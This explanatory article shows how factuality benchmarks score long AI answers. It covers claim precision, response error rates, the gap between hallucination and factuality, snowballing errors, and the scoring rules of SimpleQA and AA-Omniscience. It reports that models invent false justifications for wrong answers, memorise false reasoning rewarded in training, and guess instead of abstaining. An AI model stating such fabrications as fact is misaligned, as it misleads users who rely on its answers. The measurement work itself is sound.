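# Correct answers that contain false statements: how factuality benchmarks score long AI responses

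## What is the difference between a correct answer and an answer with no false statements?

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes text. Many people now use these models, through products like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to look up facts. A user who asks for a date, for example, usually gets a paragraph that also includes names, figures and some history. The date can be right while something else in the paragraph is wrong.

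Researchers measure such errors with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring. Many benchmarks grade only the target answer, the specific fact the question asks for. Answer accuracy is the share of questions for which the model gives the correct target answer. Other benchmarks break the whole reply into claims. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) defines a claim as a minimal factual statement that can be verified on its own against evidence. Claim precision is the share of a reply's claims that the evidence supports, and the response error rate is the share of replies with at least one false claim.

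Test conditions matter too. In a closed-book test, the model answers without documents, web search or other tools. Some tests also treat abstention separately, where the model declines to answer or replies that it does not know. Because a long reply can contain dozens of claims, researchers usually use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

### One reply, four scores

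Suppose a user asks a closed-book model when the Eiffel Tower opened, and the reply contains these ten claims.

| | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tower opened in 1889 (the target answer) | True |
| 2 | It stands on the Champ de Mars in Paris | True |
| 3 | It was the centrepiece of the 1889 World's Fair | True |
| 4 | Gustave Eiffel's company built it | True |
| 5 | Its material is wrought iron | True |
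| 6 | Construction took five years | False: a little over two years |
| 7 | It has 18,038 metal parts | True |
| 8 | Its builders used 2.5 million rivets | True |
| 9 | It overtook the Washington Monument as the world's tallest structure | True |
| 10 | It held that record until 1935 | False: until 1929 or 1930 |

Google Arts & Culture's *The Construction of the Eiffel Tower* gives the construction time as two years, two months and five days, ending on 31 March 1889. Sources differ on the date for the last row. Reuters' *Eiffel Tower grows six metres after new antenna attached* (2022) dates the loss of the record to 1929, when the Chrysler Building in New York reached its full height. Other accounts use 1930, the year the Chrysler Building opened. A checker that has only one of these dates might reject the other, but 1935 is wrong in either case.

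Answer accuracy for this reply is 1 out of 1. Claim precision is 80%. The number of false claims is two, and to the question whether the reply contains any error the answer is yes. All four verdicts are right. A quiz contestant needs only the first of them. Someone who wants to paste the paragraph into a guidebook needs to know that it contains errors at all, and then how many there are to find. Small changes to the reply push the scores in different directions:

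| Reply | Target answer | Claim precision | False claims | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten claims above | Right | 80% | 2 | Yes |
| Opening year wrong, other nine claims true | Wrong | 90% | 1 | Yes |
| The ten claims above plus ten more true ones | Right | 90% | 2 | Yes |
| "1889" and nothing else | Right | 100% | 0 | No |

The second reply has higher claim precision than the first but does not correctly answer the user's question. The third adds true claims without removing any errors, so the errors make up a smaller share of its claims. The bare "1889" is perfect on both correctness and claim precision, which is one reason some long-answer scores, including F1@K, also give credit for the number of supported claims. The 80% also depends on how the checker splits the reply into claims. Counting "on the Champ de Mars" and "in Paris" separately would give nine out of eleven, or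 82%.

### False compared with what?

A checker can test each claim for factuality, which is agreement with the world, or for faithfulness, which is agreement with a document the model received, whether or not that document is right.

A claim can be faithful to the sources an AI retrieved but false, or true but unsupported by them. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents (models that can search and use tools) on 230 real financial requests, and its records include both cases. One agent, answering a question about Benjamin Graham's *The Intelligent Investor*, wrote that inflation had averaged about 3% a year from 1915 to 1970, a figure it had found in a set of reading notes. The notes were wrong, because the book gives about 2.5% for that period and uses 3% only as an assumption about the future. Another agent correctly explained that the cost of capital includes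 both lenders' interest and the return that equity investors demand, although nothing it had retrieved contained that definition.

"Hallucination" is a looser term that broadly means false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact, and two much-cited surveys from 2023 extend it to ordinary factual errors. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object to this in *HalluLens*. They argue that factuality has to be judged against an authority outside the model, which goes out of date and which people may dispute, whereas hallucination is a mismatch between the output and what the model had access to, either its training data or its input. They call a mismatch with the input intrinsic, such as when a summary mentions an event that isn't in the article. An extrinsic hallucination departs from the training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it. The five-year construction time would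 be extrinsic if the model's training data had the right figure, since the user supplied only a question.

Bang and colleagues accept that a false statement is not a hallucination if it agrees with the training data, and that a hallucinated statement can happen to be true. They give the example of questions about the latest Summer Olympics. If a model's training data end before the 2024 Paris Games, the answer "Tokyo" is false today but consistent with that data. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Training a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge, while giving it current documents supplies the missing facts.

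Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most models, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models trained on it. To test material outside the training data, they make up animals, medicines and products, and count any reply that treats one as real as a failure. But they grade long answers by checking claims against Wikipedia pages, which a factuality test could also do, so the distinction is less clear in the grading than in the definitions.

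Papers still differ on whether to separate hallucination from factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) separates them, as *HalluLens* does. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) instead defines hallucination as any inaccurate modelling of a "world" that the user can observe, which may be a knowledge base or a single source document. It requires evaluators to state which world they mean, which seems sensible under either definition.

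Readers also need to know the numerator and denominator of a published hallucination rate. If a model receives 100 questions, declines 50, answers 40 correctly and gets 10 wrong, its answer accuracy is 40%. Its hallucination rate is 10% of all questions or 20% of the questions it attempted. Bang and colleagues divide by attempted questions in their short-answer test.

### From false claims to faulty responses

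A model with high claim precision can still put an error into a large share of its responses. The arithmetic is short if each claim is false with the same probability p, independently of the rest. A single claim is then true with probability 1 − p, and all n claims in a response are true with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one false claim is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 2% and n = 30, the chance that a response contains at least one false claim is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. At the same p, the chance is 18% for a response of ten claims and 70% for one of sixty. For a response of thirty claims to have a 5% chance of containing an error, p would have to be about 1 in 585.

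Independence is a strong assumption, and false claims often come in groups. Grouping leaves the average number of false claims per response at np, which is 0.6 in the thirty-claim example, and changes how many responses share them:

response error rate = np ÷ (average number of false claims in the responses that have any)

If errors are independent, responses with at least one false claim contain about 1.3 on average, which means 45% of responses have one. If errors always came in threes, the rate would be 20%. It could be as low as 2%, if all the false claims were in responses that were entirely false, or as high as 60%, if no response contained more than one.

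Variation between questions is enough to group errors together. Suppose the model makes no errors on half of the questions and the other half have p = 4%. The average is still 2%, but the response error rate falls from 45% to 35%. If the model errs on only one question in ten, with p = 20% there, the rate falls to about 10%. Zhou and colleagues found that the worst tenth of questions accounted for between 38% and 93% of the claims that their audit refuted or could not confirm, depending on the agent. Some of the unconfirmed claims may be true, so this is only indirect evidence about false claims.

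A single mistake can also produce several false claims. For *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos from company filings, then checked the claims against the same filings. One memo on the retailer Home Depot listed comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the earnings release gives it as 0.8%. Of the 402 refuted claims by Codex, the OpenAI agent that wrote the memo, 132 were errors of this kind.

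Luo and colleagues give the formula for independent errors but don't use it to predict, because errors may cluster. The filings refuted 1.77% of Codex's claims, and its memos averaged 63.2 claims, so the formula gives errors in about 68% of memos. The actual figure was 37%, and the affected memos averaged three refuted claims each. For the DeepSeek agent, the formula gives 43% and the actual figure was 40%, so its errors were spread across memos almost as if they were independent. Human reviewers upheld 188 of 200 sampled refutations, which suggests that false alarms explain little of these results.

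Smaller studies also give mixed results. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) reports hallucinations in 12 of 40 responses to questions about documents. The affected responses averaged four hallucinations each for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT, though the NotebookLM average is based on only two responses. Das and colleagues found that about 61% of the affected answers from legal AI systems contained exactly one unsupported or contradicted claim. But those answers were short, averaging between 4 and 18 claims depending on the system, which left less room for errors to cluster.

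*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in errors over the course of a response in its own data, though it cites earlier work that found more errors toward the end. Errors may cluster more because questions differ than because one false claim leads to the next.

Risk can also vary between claims within a response. If five of thirty claims each have a 12% chance of being false and the other twenty-five are safe, the average is again 2%, and the response error rate is 47%, slightly higher than if all thirty claims had equal, independent risks. But length matters less in this case, because adding safe statements improves a response's claim precision while barely changing its chance of containing an error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a similar argument about tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one after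 another. It argues that most of the risk lies in a few key tokens, whose number grows more slowly than the text, so long outputs fail far less often than a constant error rate would imply.

The share of responses that contain a hallucinated claim can't be inferred from the share of claims that are hallucinated, or vice versa, because the number of claims per response varies. Two of the agent set-ups in *AgenticFinBench* each had a hallucinated claim in 41.7% of their responses. One wrote about 39 claims per response and hallucinated 2.38% of them, while the other wrote about 127 and hallucinated 0.62%.

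### Omissions, misleading truths and outdated facts

The two errors in the Eiffel Tower reply are additions, false claims that the user did not ask for. A reply can have other faults that a count of false claims misses or measures badly.

The simplest case is an omission. The reply leaves out that the builders celebrated completion on 31 March 1889 and that the public was not admitted until 15 May. Someone compiling a timeline would want both dates, but leaving them out does not lower claim precision, because a missing statement is not a claim. The Home Depot memo, by contrast, contains a false claim, that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth. Leaving out the figure without saying this would have been an omission.

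True statements can mislead. For example, the Eiffel Tower is 11 metres taller than the Chrysler Building because of the aerials on its top. Someone who reads this in a passage about height records could easily and wrongly conclude that the Chrysler Building never took the record from the Eiffel Tower. A checker that assesses each claim separately will still mark the sentence as true.

Outdated facts are harder to classify. The Eiffel Tower measured 324 metres until March 2022, when a new antenna raised it to 330, Reuters reported. A model that now gives 324 metres fails a factuality test, but it has not hallucinated by the *HalluLens* definition if its training data contain the old figure. The claim would also be faithful if the user had supplied an old guidebook that gave that height. Sometimes the evidence is too old for the claim. Some of the memos that Luo and colleagues checked described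 events after the quarter covered by the filings. The filings could not contradict these claims, so they tended to be labelled "unverified", which does not count as an error.

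## Why does a model that knows the answer add false details to it?

A language model writes a reply one token at a time. At each step it processes the question and everything it has written so far, and produces a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the step. No part of this loop looks up a fact or checks the last sentence. The model can write a correction later, but it can't change what it has already written.

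The probabilities come mainly from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. Its penalty at each token is −log P(token | preceding text), which is smaller when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. As Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) point out in *From Architecture to Output*, the formula has no term for truth. The model learns a strong preference for the right words when thousands of documents repeat a fact, but it may learn to prefer only the right kind of words when few documents mention it. Almost any text about the Eiffel Tower mentions 1889, but far fewer give the construction time, so after "construction took" a model may have learned to expect a number of years without learning which number.

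The model therefore has to recall each added detail separately, and the detail is often a rarer fact than the one the user wanted. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which argues that most grading rewards guessing, gives an example of failed recall. The open model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at one question, although it was told to give a date only if it knew it.

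Earlier text in a reply can also lead the model to add false details, because every new token depends on the text before it. During pretraining that text comes from the training documents, but in use it is the model's own, including any mistakes. The model may therefore write a false detail because it lacks the fact, or it may have the fact and still write something else because of the earlier text. Experiments have had some trouble distinguishing these two causes.

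### The same facts, asked singly and together

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tests whether a model that can supply a fact when asked for it alone also gets it right in a longer reply. Its benchmark, SLAQ, covers 600 topics from English Wikipedia, half from the most-viewed pages and half from the least-viewed. For each topic, an OpenAI model wrote five short questions and one long question that asks for the same five facts in order, and the researchers checked the questions by hand. For the Punic Wars, the five facts are the dates of the first war, the length of the wars, the two powers that fought, the name of the Carthaginian general, and what he crossed Italy with (elephants).

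Sixteen small open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), answered both versions closed-book. A model judge compared the answers with the references and agreed with a human annotator on 92% of the short answers and about 95% of the long ones.

All but the two smallest models did better on the short questions. Depending on the model, 73% to 78% of facts were either right in both formats or wrong in both. Much of this agreement could be chance, since two unrelated sets of answers that were each 40% accurate would match 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). Every model had more facts wrong in both formats than right in both. The largest difference was 51 percentage points, which at 75% matching means that 63% of facts were wrong in both formats and only 12% were right in both. Missing knowledge explains most of these models' errors. The other 22% to 27% of facts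 were right in only one format, usually the short questions. These facts come closest to the case of a model that knows something and gets it wrong anyway.

In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first requested fact to 30.1% for the fifth, or about five points per position. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute this to a load that builds up as a model handles several requests at once. But the long question kept the order in which the OpenAI model had written the short ones, which probably started with the basics of the encyclopedia article. The 51.3% is also higher than most of the models' overall scores on the short questions, which is odd unless the first questions were easier. And the judge's instructions give zero to any fact that the long answer leaves out, so part of the decline could be omissions rather than false statements. The accuracy of the short answers at each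 position would show how much of the fall comes from harder questions, but they report accuracy by position only for the long answers.

### What the streaks can and cannot show

Right and wrong answers also came in streaks. Accuracy was 45% after one right answer and 57% after four. It was 30% after one wrong answer and 24% after three. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues conclude that errors lead to further errors, and that correct answers make later ones more likely to be correct.

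The benchmark would produce streaks even if no answer affected any other, because half of its topics are popular and half are obscure. If a model had a 60% chance of getting each fact right on popular topics and a 20% chance on obscure ones, independently of its other answers, it would average 40%, about the level of SLAQ's long answers. Four right answers in a row would be 81 times as likely on a popular topic as on an obscure one (0.6⁴ ÷ 0.2⁴), so after such a streak the next fact would almost certainly concern a popular topic.

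| Chance that the next fact is right | SLAQ | Independent answers, two kinds of topic |
|---|---|---|
| After a wrong answer | 30% | 33% |
| After four right answers | 57% | 60% |
| After a right answer | 45% | 50% |
| After three wrong answers | 24% | 24% |

The close fit is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out the fall in accuracy with position. But the streaks alone are not evidence that one error causes the next. Pooling 16 models of different ability would add to the streaks. A fair test would be to look for the same streaks across the five short answers, which can't influence each other because a model gives them separately.

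The researchers also examined the internal components of four of the models. They took 240 facts, half answered correctly in both the short and long answers and half in only one. For each fact, they switched off the model's components one at a time and measured how far the score of the answer's tokens fell. They then collected components, starting with the most important, until these recovered 90% of the original score, and compared the sets for the short and long answers. The two sets shared 31.6% of their components when both answers were right and 27.2% when only one was. A simple classifier using six similarity measures of this kind could tell the two groups of facts apart about three times in four, compared with half the time by guessing.

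When a model gets a fact right in only one format, the two answers involve somewhat different components. It is less clear whether this explains the error, because the right and wrong answers also contain different words, which could account for some of the difference in components.

### Can one false claim lead to another?

Researchers call the idea that errors cause further errors "snowballing", a term from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023). The paper tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set asked whether a number was prime, the second whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the third whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models began with "yes" or "no", before showing any working, more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT was right on only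 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on 17%.

The models then justified their answers with false statements. GPT-4, for example, said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When shown its own false justifications in a new conversation, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models had apparently written these statements to stay consistent with their opening word.

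This shows that lack of knowledge can't be the only cause, but these tests differ considerably from the Eiffel Tower reply. The opening answer in the tests is wrong, so only a false statement could support it. A correct target answer needs no false support, so snowballing can begin only after some other detail has gone wrong. The test questions also require calculation or search more than recall, and Zhang and colleagues only hypothesize that snowballing extends to open-ended text.

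Sadi and colleagues tested for snowballing in factual recall. They collected 111 answers in which a model had got a hard factual question wrong and then built on the mistake. They replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue. Leaving out a few refusals, the share of answers with a further error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact reduced further errors about as much, so the drop is weaker evidence for snowballing than it looks. When they asked the questions again with no earlier answer in view, the models got only 2 of the 111 right.

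So these models were mostly not suppressing something they knew. Any change to the text may have interrupted a series of invented claims, or the later claims may have been unrelated inventions that happened to appear less often after the change. The drop is probably exaggerated too, because the researchers chose answers in which the model had built on a mistake, and almost any rewritten version of those would have looked better. Nearly two-thirds of the answers came from a single 7-billion-parameter model.

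The best evidence that earlier errors directly influence later output comes from a task that requires no recall of facts. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026), models wrote out the complement of a long DNA sequence, swapping A with T and C with G. The researchers added or fixed errors in the letters a model had already written, then had it write the next letter again. More errors in the earlier text made the next letter less likely to be right, and adding errors lowered accuracy more than fixing them raised it. The overall share of errors mattered roughly twice as much as the share among the last ten letters.

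This experiment does establish cause, because the edits changed nothing else. But a run of wrongly paired letters could look like examples of a different rule, while a wrong date in a biography doesn't suggest one.

In biographies, an early error has almost no effect on the accuracy of later claims. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write about 183 people, then changed facts in the opening sentence, for example changing Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. GPT-4o continued from both versions. Claim precision in the second sentence was 92.0% after the original opening and 91.5% after the altered one. Across all the text after the opening, it was 90.8% for the original and 91.2% for the altered version. This is a fairly weak test because little else in a biography depends on a birth date. A false profession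 might lead to more errors.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether false claims appeared next to each other in the unaltered biographies. The correlation between neighbouring claims was about 0.1, and it was near zero for claims further apart. Their formula compares each claim with the average for its own biography, so obscure subjects alone can't produce this correlation, though they can produce SLAQ's streaks. One claim may still influence the next, but any such influence is weak and fades quickly.

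### Running out of well-known facts

Precision still fell as the biographies grew. When Zhao and colleagues asked for about 100 words, evidence from Wikipedia or Google supported 94.5% of the claims, compared with 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. Precision fell less, from 98.1% to 96.9%, in descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. The automatic checker agreed with human annotators on 89% of a sample of 786 claims, so the absolute figures may be somewhat off, though the trend is steady.

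One possible cause is the length of the text, which gives the model more to process at each step. To test this, the researchers asked for two sections and checked only the second, a 200-word account of the person's career. The first section covered early life or personal life and ranged from about 100 to 500 words. Lengthening the first section barely changed precision in the career section, which went from 92.5% to 92.3% when the first section covered early life and from 92.5% to 92.8% when it covered personal life.

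Amit and colleagues did find that length itself reduced performance in the DNA task, separately from the effect of earlier errors. They estimated this effect statistically and did not vary length directly. Nearly all of the decline came within the first 67 letters, and even the shortest opening section in the biographies was longer than that, so the results may not conflict.

Zhao and colleagues favour another cause, which they call "facts exhaustion". A short biography can keep to the facts the model knows best, but a longer one has to use facts it knows less well. If so, 400 words on one part of a life should contain more errors than 400 words divided between two parts, because the divided version can use just the facts the model knows best about each. The researchers compared the two arrangements, keeping the topics and total word count the same. Precision was 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points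 higher when the biography covered two topics. For early life and career, it rose from 86.0% to 88.3%.

The test supports the explanation only indirectly, because nobody can list which facts GPT-4o has learned. One of the paper's examples fits the explanation rather poorly. In a 100-word response, GPT-4o wrote that the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in February 2010. In the 200-word version, it gave the year as 2009, which is wrong. GPT-4o had recalled the same fact less accurately, rather than running out of facts and turning to a more obscure one.

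Exhaustion also can't explain the decline in SLAQ, where the question determines which facts the model must give, so it can't choose the ones it knows best. Harder questions and omissions are more likely explanations there. For ordinary requests such as "tell me about this person", where the model chooses what to include, exhaustion is the best supported of the explanations that Zhao and colleagues tested. But their tests used only one model, from 2024.

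### More claims, more true ones and more false ones

Precision falls by much less than the number of claims grows. If the number of claims is proportional to length, a 500-word biography contains 4.8 times as many true claims as a 100-word one and 8.6 times as many false ones. Even if precision had stayed at 94.5%, the longer biography would contain five times as many false claims, so most of the extra errors come from saying more. A user who asks for more detail gets more correct information and more mistakes, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

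OpenAI gave a similar explanation for why o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem in text before it answers, hallucinated more than the earlier o1. According to the *o3 and o4 mini system card* (April 2025), o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, accuracy rose from 47% for o1 to 59% for o3, while the hallucination rate rose from 16% to 33%.

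OpenAI does not state the denominator for these rates. On SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions, o3's accuracy and hallucination rate add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that both are shares of all questions. If the same holds for PersonQA, o1 answered 63% of the questions and o3 answered 92%. For every hundred questions, o3 gave 29 more answers, a net gain of 12 right and 17 wrong. The extra answers were right only about 41% of the time, against 75% for the questions that o1 answered. As with the biographies, the additional claims seem to come from less reliable knowledge. The difference between the models was much smaller on SimpleQA, and OpenAI said that it needed more research to understand the cause.

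### Right answers reached through false statements

A correct answer can also follow false statements. Zhang and colleagues noticed this when they told their models to think step by step. Accuracy improved a great deal, but some correct answers were based on invalid reasoning.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, studied what happens when training rewards correct answers that contain false statements. In their example, a model correctly answers "Mount Everest" after stating in its reasoning that the mountain is in Arizona and is 3,000 metres tall, claims that it then withdraws. A common form of reinforcement learning has the model try each question several times and scores each attempt only by its final answer. It then makes every token in the better attempts more likely, including those that place Everest in Arizona.

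Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models in this way on two sets of questions, one on general trivia and the other on stories the models had to remember. False statements were common in the reasoning behind correct answers. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as a judge, found a false fact in 27% to 46% of reasoning sentences on the trivia questions and 44% to 55% on the story questions.

To see whether the models retained these statements, the researchers turned each one into a multiple-choice question with the false statement among the options. They then measured how often the model picked it at several points in training:

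memorisation score = average recall of the false statement after the model was trained on it − recall just before

The average score was 4.83 percentage points. For false statements from questions outside the training set it was 0.17, so the rise isn't a general side effect of training. False statements from attempts with wrong final answers scored close to zero or below, which suggests that the reward caused the rise. On the trivia questions, where the researchers could compare false claims the model had withdrawn with those it hadn't, the model memorised both about equally well. The models also became 7.23 points less likely, on average, to choose "none of the above".

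Picking a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, so these figures do not measure how often the models would repeat the statements in an ordinary reply. But Atmakuru and Goyal also found that the models gave the false statements a higher probability after the training update, even with no options to choose from. After such an update, a model's own earlier errors are part of what it recalls.

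## What do short-answer tests score, and what do they ignore?

The simplest way to test a model's factual knowledge is to ask it for one fact and compare the reply with an answer key. OpenAI's SimpleQA, from late 2024, became the standard example. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain that they limited SimpleQA to short questions because long responses are much harder to check. They acknowledge that this leaves open whether a model that answers short questions well also writes accurate long answers.

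SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Human annotators wrote each question to have a single answer that would not change over time. A question about where Barack and Michelle Obama met had to specify a city or a company, because otherwise "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. A second annotator answered each question independently, and the researchers dropped the question if the two answers differed. The annotators also saw four answers from OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one was wrong.

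A model judge gives each response one of three grades. A response is "correct" if it fully contains the target answer and doesn't contradict it. It is "incorrect" if it contradicts the target, even if the model hedges. It is "not attempted" if it neither gives the full target nor contradicts it, such as when the model says "I don't know" or suggests searching the web.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions asked about the founding of Colombian municipalities), balanced the topics, and corrected or dropped questions on which sources disagreed. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 54.5% of the new set correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 72.1%. Haas and colleagues also rewrote the judge's instructions, including the rule on extra details.

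### How the judge treats extra details

Both versions of the instructions use the names of Barack Obama's children as an example. One sample reply names Malia and Sasha and adds their dates of birth, and the instructions count it as correct. The judge receives the question, the target answer and the reply, but it has no dates of birth to check the reply against. "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect because a third child contradicts the target. Under the newer rules, a model therefore loses the point for a false name but not for a false birthday.

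The original instructions were less clear about this, allowing hedging and guessing as long as "the response contains no incorrect information or contradictions". A strict reader might fail a hedged answer for a wrong birthday, although the judge could detect the mistake only if it already had the correct date. The 2025 version replaces that wording with "Only the direct answer matters" and tells the judge to ignore anything else that does not contradict the target.

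Haas and colleagues made the change after looking for responses that the old judge graded inconsistently. They had it grade each response ten times, with a setting that makes its output more random, and read the responses whose grades varied most. Correct answers with extra information were one recurring pattern. In their example, the question is who governed the Indian state of Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949. The model correctly named Sri Prakasa, then added that he served until 27 May 1950. Haas and colleagues do not say whether the later date is right, and under the new rule the grade doesn't depend on it.

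The same is true of a question about the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour, where the target answer is 105 kilometres. A model replied that extreme heat had shortened the race to 103. Neither judge's grade depends on whether there was a heatwave. The old judge marked the answer as incorrect, and the new one marks it as correct because it accepts anything from 103 to 107.

The rule makes sense for a test of recall, because a judge with no evidence about the extra details could only guess whether they are true. But it gives the Eiffel Tower reply, which contains two errors, the same grade as an answer of just "1889".

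### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then filtered and revised them (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). For instance, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent changed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

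Models answer without looking anything up, and they are told that it is better to admit not knowing than to be wrong. They are also asked for "JUST the answer (no explanation)", so most extra details never appear. If a model adds some anyway, the judge can compare them only with the target answer, as in SimpleQA. In the judge's instructions, a sample reply that gives the acronym "NAS" and then says what it stands for is marked correct because it contains the required information.

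The judge has a fourth grade, partially correct, for answers at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" when the target answer is 24.8. Answers can also be too detailed. If the target answer for a company's profit is 28 million dollars, then under the instructions "28.1 million" is partially correct, whether or not the extra digit is right.

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions. The three scores are:

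accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100. A model that declined every question would get 0, which would have ranked fourth at launch because only three of the 36 models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1 in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed questions that had become too easy for current models, and the new set has 3,000 questions. Most models therefore score lower on the new set, so a drop between versions does not mean that a model got worse. The company had also replaced the model judge in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

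### What a 57% hallucination rate means

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so Fable gave about 79 − 67 = 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. It failed to answer 21 correctly, so its hallucination rate was about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%. Both published scores are rounded, and rounding alone means the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

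The 57% is the share of Fable's 21 missed questions on which it gave a wrong answer, not the share of all its answers that were wrong. It abstained or was partially correct on the other nine. If it abstained on all nine, it answered 91 questions and got 13% of them wrong, which is the more useful figure for someone judging whether one of its answers is wrong.

Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4%, so it gave at most about four wrong answers per 100 questions, and only two if it got half the questions right. A low rate doesn't show how much a model knows, but Argon's accuracy can't have been above about 66%, because the third-highest net score was 64 and Argon was not in the top three. Fable therefore gave at least 13 more right answers per 100 questions than Argon, and roughly 8 to 11 more wrong ones.

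The denominator also complicates comparisons over time. The last column of this table is derived from the other figures, as is Fable's hallucination rate.

| Model | Question set | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 launch | 16% | 26% | 22 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 launch | 39% | 64% | 39 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 launch | 39% | 81% | 49 |
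| Claude Fable 5.2 | Version 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | 12 |

Fable's rate is more than twice Haiku's, even though Fable gave about half as many wrong answers and was tested on a set without the easiest questions. Haiku's rate was low because it abstained or gave partial answers on about 62% of questions. As a model's accuracy rises, fewer questions remain in the denominator, so the rate can rise even while the number of wrong answers falls.

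Very small models can also do well on this measure. LFM3-1.7B, which has about 1.7 billion parameters and presumably declined most of the questions, had the third-lowest rate on the December board, at 8%. The strongest model may rank much lower. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on accuracy and 15th on hallucination when Anthropic released it.

The net score avoids this problem but depends on the choice of penalty. Wei and colleagues suggested giving one point for a correct answer, none for an abstention and −*p* for a wrong answer, where *p* is the penalty. Artificial Analysis set *p* at 1. With a penalty of 9, which Wei and colleagues use as an example, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are right. Fable would fall to 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, while Argon would get 50 − 9 × 2 = 32 if it answered half the questions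 correctly and two wrongly. A penalty of 1 suits a user for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, but a wrong dosage or legal citation could do far more harm than that.

### The effect of abstaining less

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports nearly the same net score on the public AA-Omniscience questions for two models that abstained at different rates. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was 0.57 (57 on Artificial Analysis' scale), slightly below that of Mythos 5 but within the margin of error.

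If the net score barely changed, right and wrong answers must have increased by about the same amount. If Mythos 5.1 did about as well as its predecessor on the questions that both answered, it got only about half of the additional questions right. OpenAI's o3 showed a similar pattern on PersonQA, where about 41% of its extra answers were right. Mythos 5.1's hallucination rate must also have risen, because it gave more wrong answers and there were fewer questions in the denominator. A user who checks every answer might still prefer the newer model because it gives more correct answers, but someone who copies answers straight into a document would probably be better off with the older one.

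Two models can have nearly the same main score in SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified but give very different numbers of wrong answers. This F-score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions that the model answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions that it answered correctly. A harmonic mean is a kind of average that stays closer to the lower figure. In the results that Haas and colleagues report, Claude Opus 4 had an F-score of 28.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 28.2. Claude attempted 35.5% of the questions and gave about 16 wrong answers per 100 questions asked, while Gemini attempted 96.9% and gave about 69. These counts are the percentage of questions attempted minus the percentage answered correctly.

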